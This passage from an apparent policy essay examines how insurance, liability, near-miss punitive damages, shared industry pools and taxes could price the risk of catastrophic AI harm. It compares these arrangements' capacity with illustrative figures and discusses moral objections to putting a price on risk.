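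The price would depend almost entirely on whose estimate the insurer believed. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure was 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, which implies a charge of $20 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. Assuming the same death toll per pandemic, Fouchier's estimate implies a charge of about $6,000 per laboratory-year.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that it reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring, pricing and conditions outweigh this moral hazard. He expects the largest benefit for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, where ordinary market discipline is weak. He would require a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophe, preferably through a single specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own.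 He would also ban pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but says it did not fund the research.)

A single insurer would avoid a price war, which is a serious danger when claims are this rare. An insurer that covered all 200 models in the example for free would have a 99.9% chance of paying no claims in ten years. It would have money at stake, but it would almost never learn from its results that its price was too low.

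Cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt that insurance reduces risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the American think tank CSIS, describes a study by the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff. They found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced security requirements inconsistently and arguably helped to finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Car insurers did better, founding and funding an institute whose crash tests have shaped vehicle design, but they had frequent accidents to learn from.

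### What insurers sold and excluded in 2026

Insurers have been withdrawing from AI risk faster than they have learned to price it. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard American policies introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* reports that one of them removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026. CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. Insurers that obtain approval don't have to use the exclusions, and AIG, which obtained it, said it had no current plans to do so.

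Some insurers sell AI cover, but only in small amounts. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, AIUC offers the same limit, and Armilla AI offers up to $25 million. OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. The head of the insurer Testudo told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars' worth, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (republished by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). Some AI policies also exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could include any frontier model.

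Insurers mainly fear the correlated failure described earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) cites an executive at the broker Aon, who said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. Some policies therefore exclude any failure that hits many customers at once. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

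CSIS's review of American, European and Chinese policy mentions compulsory catastrophe insurance for AI developers only as a proposal. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for such a requirement, modeled on insurance for nuclear power. Illinois and New York have instead passed laws that require frontier developers to undergo outside audits.

### When the harm exceeds what anyone can pay

Insurance and liability, unlike a tax, are limited by the fact that a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion runs a 5 in a million risk of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, its expected loss is $2.5 million, a twentieth of the tax. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, one ten times worse would cost it nothing more. If the catastrophe kills everyone or destroys the legal system, no court will make the company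 pay.

The law professor Gabriel Weil would collect the money earlier, from near misses. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, for smaller harms that are related to an uninsurable danger. A simple version of the calculation is

punitive damages = probability of catastrophe × uninsurable loss ÷ probability of a near miss.

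If a developer's model has a 5 in a million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 1% chance of a related near miss, the damages for the near miss would be $5 billion. Before release, the developer would face an expected payment of $50 million, the same as the tax. But if the chance of a near miss were only 1 in 10,000, the damages would have to be $500 billion, and the developer would again be judgment-proof.

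Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that his method works poorly for dangers that give few warnings. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk, so he wants the damages to depend heavily on whether the same precautions would prevent both. American law would also need to change, because courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that didn't happen. For dangers that give few warnings, he would require developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, and they couldn't train or deploy the model until an insurer agreed to cover it.

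Punishing near misses also gives companies a reason to hide them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wanted any pricing scheme for laboratories to avoid this, because people use honest reports to learn how to prevent accidents. A law based on Weil's proposal would need to require companies to report near misses, and to set the penalty for concealment higher than the damages they could avoid by hiding one.

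Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay any damages the responsible company can't. Under his shared residual liability, each would owe a share in proportion to its riskiness, so rivals would have a reason to watch one another and share safety techniques. To limit moral hazard, the others would normally pay only after the responsible company had exhausted its assets. He suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, model size and revenue. None of these falls when a company improves its safeguards, so the formula would do little to reward developers for being careful.

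The scheme increases the money available, but five companies worth $500 billion each could still pay at most $2.5 trillion, a quarter of the assumed loss. Weil similarly expects joint liability to raise the largest payable sum less than tenfold. And if all five companies' models failed because of the same flaw, each company would already be using its assets to pay for the harm its own models caused.

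The American nuclear industry already has a version of this arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance, and if any operator has an accident, all of them contribute to a second layer. The federal government backs both layers. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the Act caps the industry's liability at the most insurance it can obtain. The Paris Convention on nuclear liability also uses layers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) puts these at no less than €700 million of private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from member states collectively.

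A July 2026 industry report, described by CSIS, outlines an AI version of nuclear accident insurance, with about $500 million of private cover and a shared pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS supports this layered approach but notes that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places under one regulator. A flaw in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, so a law would have to define in advance what counts as a single AI catastrophe.

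The table compares what a 5 in a million risk of a $10 trillion loss would cost under each arrangement, using $20 billion for the shared pool.

| Who pays | Most they can pay | Expected cost per model | Share of the full $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer, at OpenAI's reported limit | $300 million | $1,500 | 0.003% |
| A shared pool like the nuclear one | $20 billion | $100,000 | 0.2% |
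| One company, with all its assets | $500 billion | $2.5 million | 5% |
| Five companies under shared liability | $2.5 trillion | $12.5 million | 25% |

These arrangements can compensate victims of smaller disasters, and an insurer's conditions may prevent some accidents. But all of these arrangements put far too low a price on the worst outcomes. Only a charge that developers pay in advance, such as a tax or the price of a permit, can cover the full expected harm.

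### Whether a price is a licence to endanger others

Even a correct price may seem to permit something that no payment should allow. The philosopher Michael Sandel argued in 1997 that selling rights to pollute removes the stigma from pollution, because a fee, unlike a fine, doesn't express disapproval. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) found such an effect even with a fine. When day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Similarly, an AI developer that now holds back a doubtful model out of conscience might release it once it had paid the tax.

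A tax alone also sets no upper limit on risk. If the assumed loss is $10 trillion, the tax on a 1% risk of catastrophe is $100 billion, and a company that expected $1 trillion in profit would pay it. The company would then impose ten times the society's ten-year risk budget on people who never agreed to it.

Any tax would be less permissive than the current arrangement, in which developers pay almost nothing for the danger they create. But this doesn't answer people who think the largest risks should be forbidden. A regulator can address their objection by combining the price with a cap that no developer could pay to exceed, such as the limits per release and per year described earlier. Developers would still pay for the risk they took below the cap, which would give them a reason to reduce it further.

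The cap has to hold even when meeting it becomes expensive. Governments sometimes weaken a permit scheme by promising to sell extra permits if the price passes a certain level. If the regulator in the four-party case promised to sell extra permits at $80 million, and reducing risk cost twice as much as expected, the total risk would rise to 1,700 in a million, just as it would under a tax.
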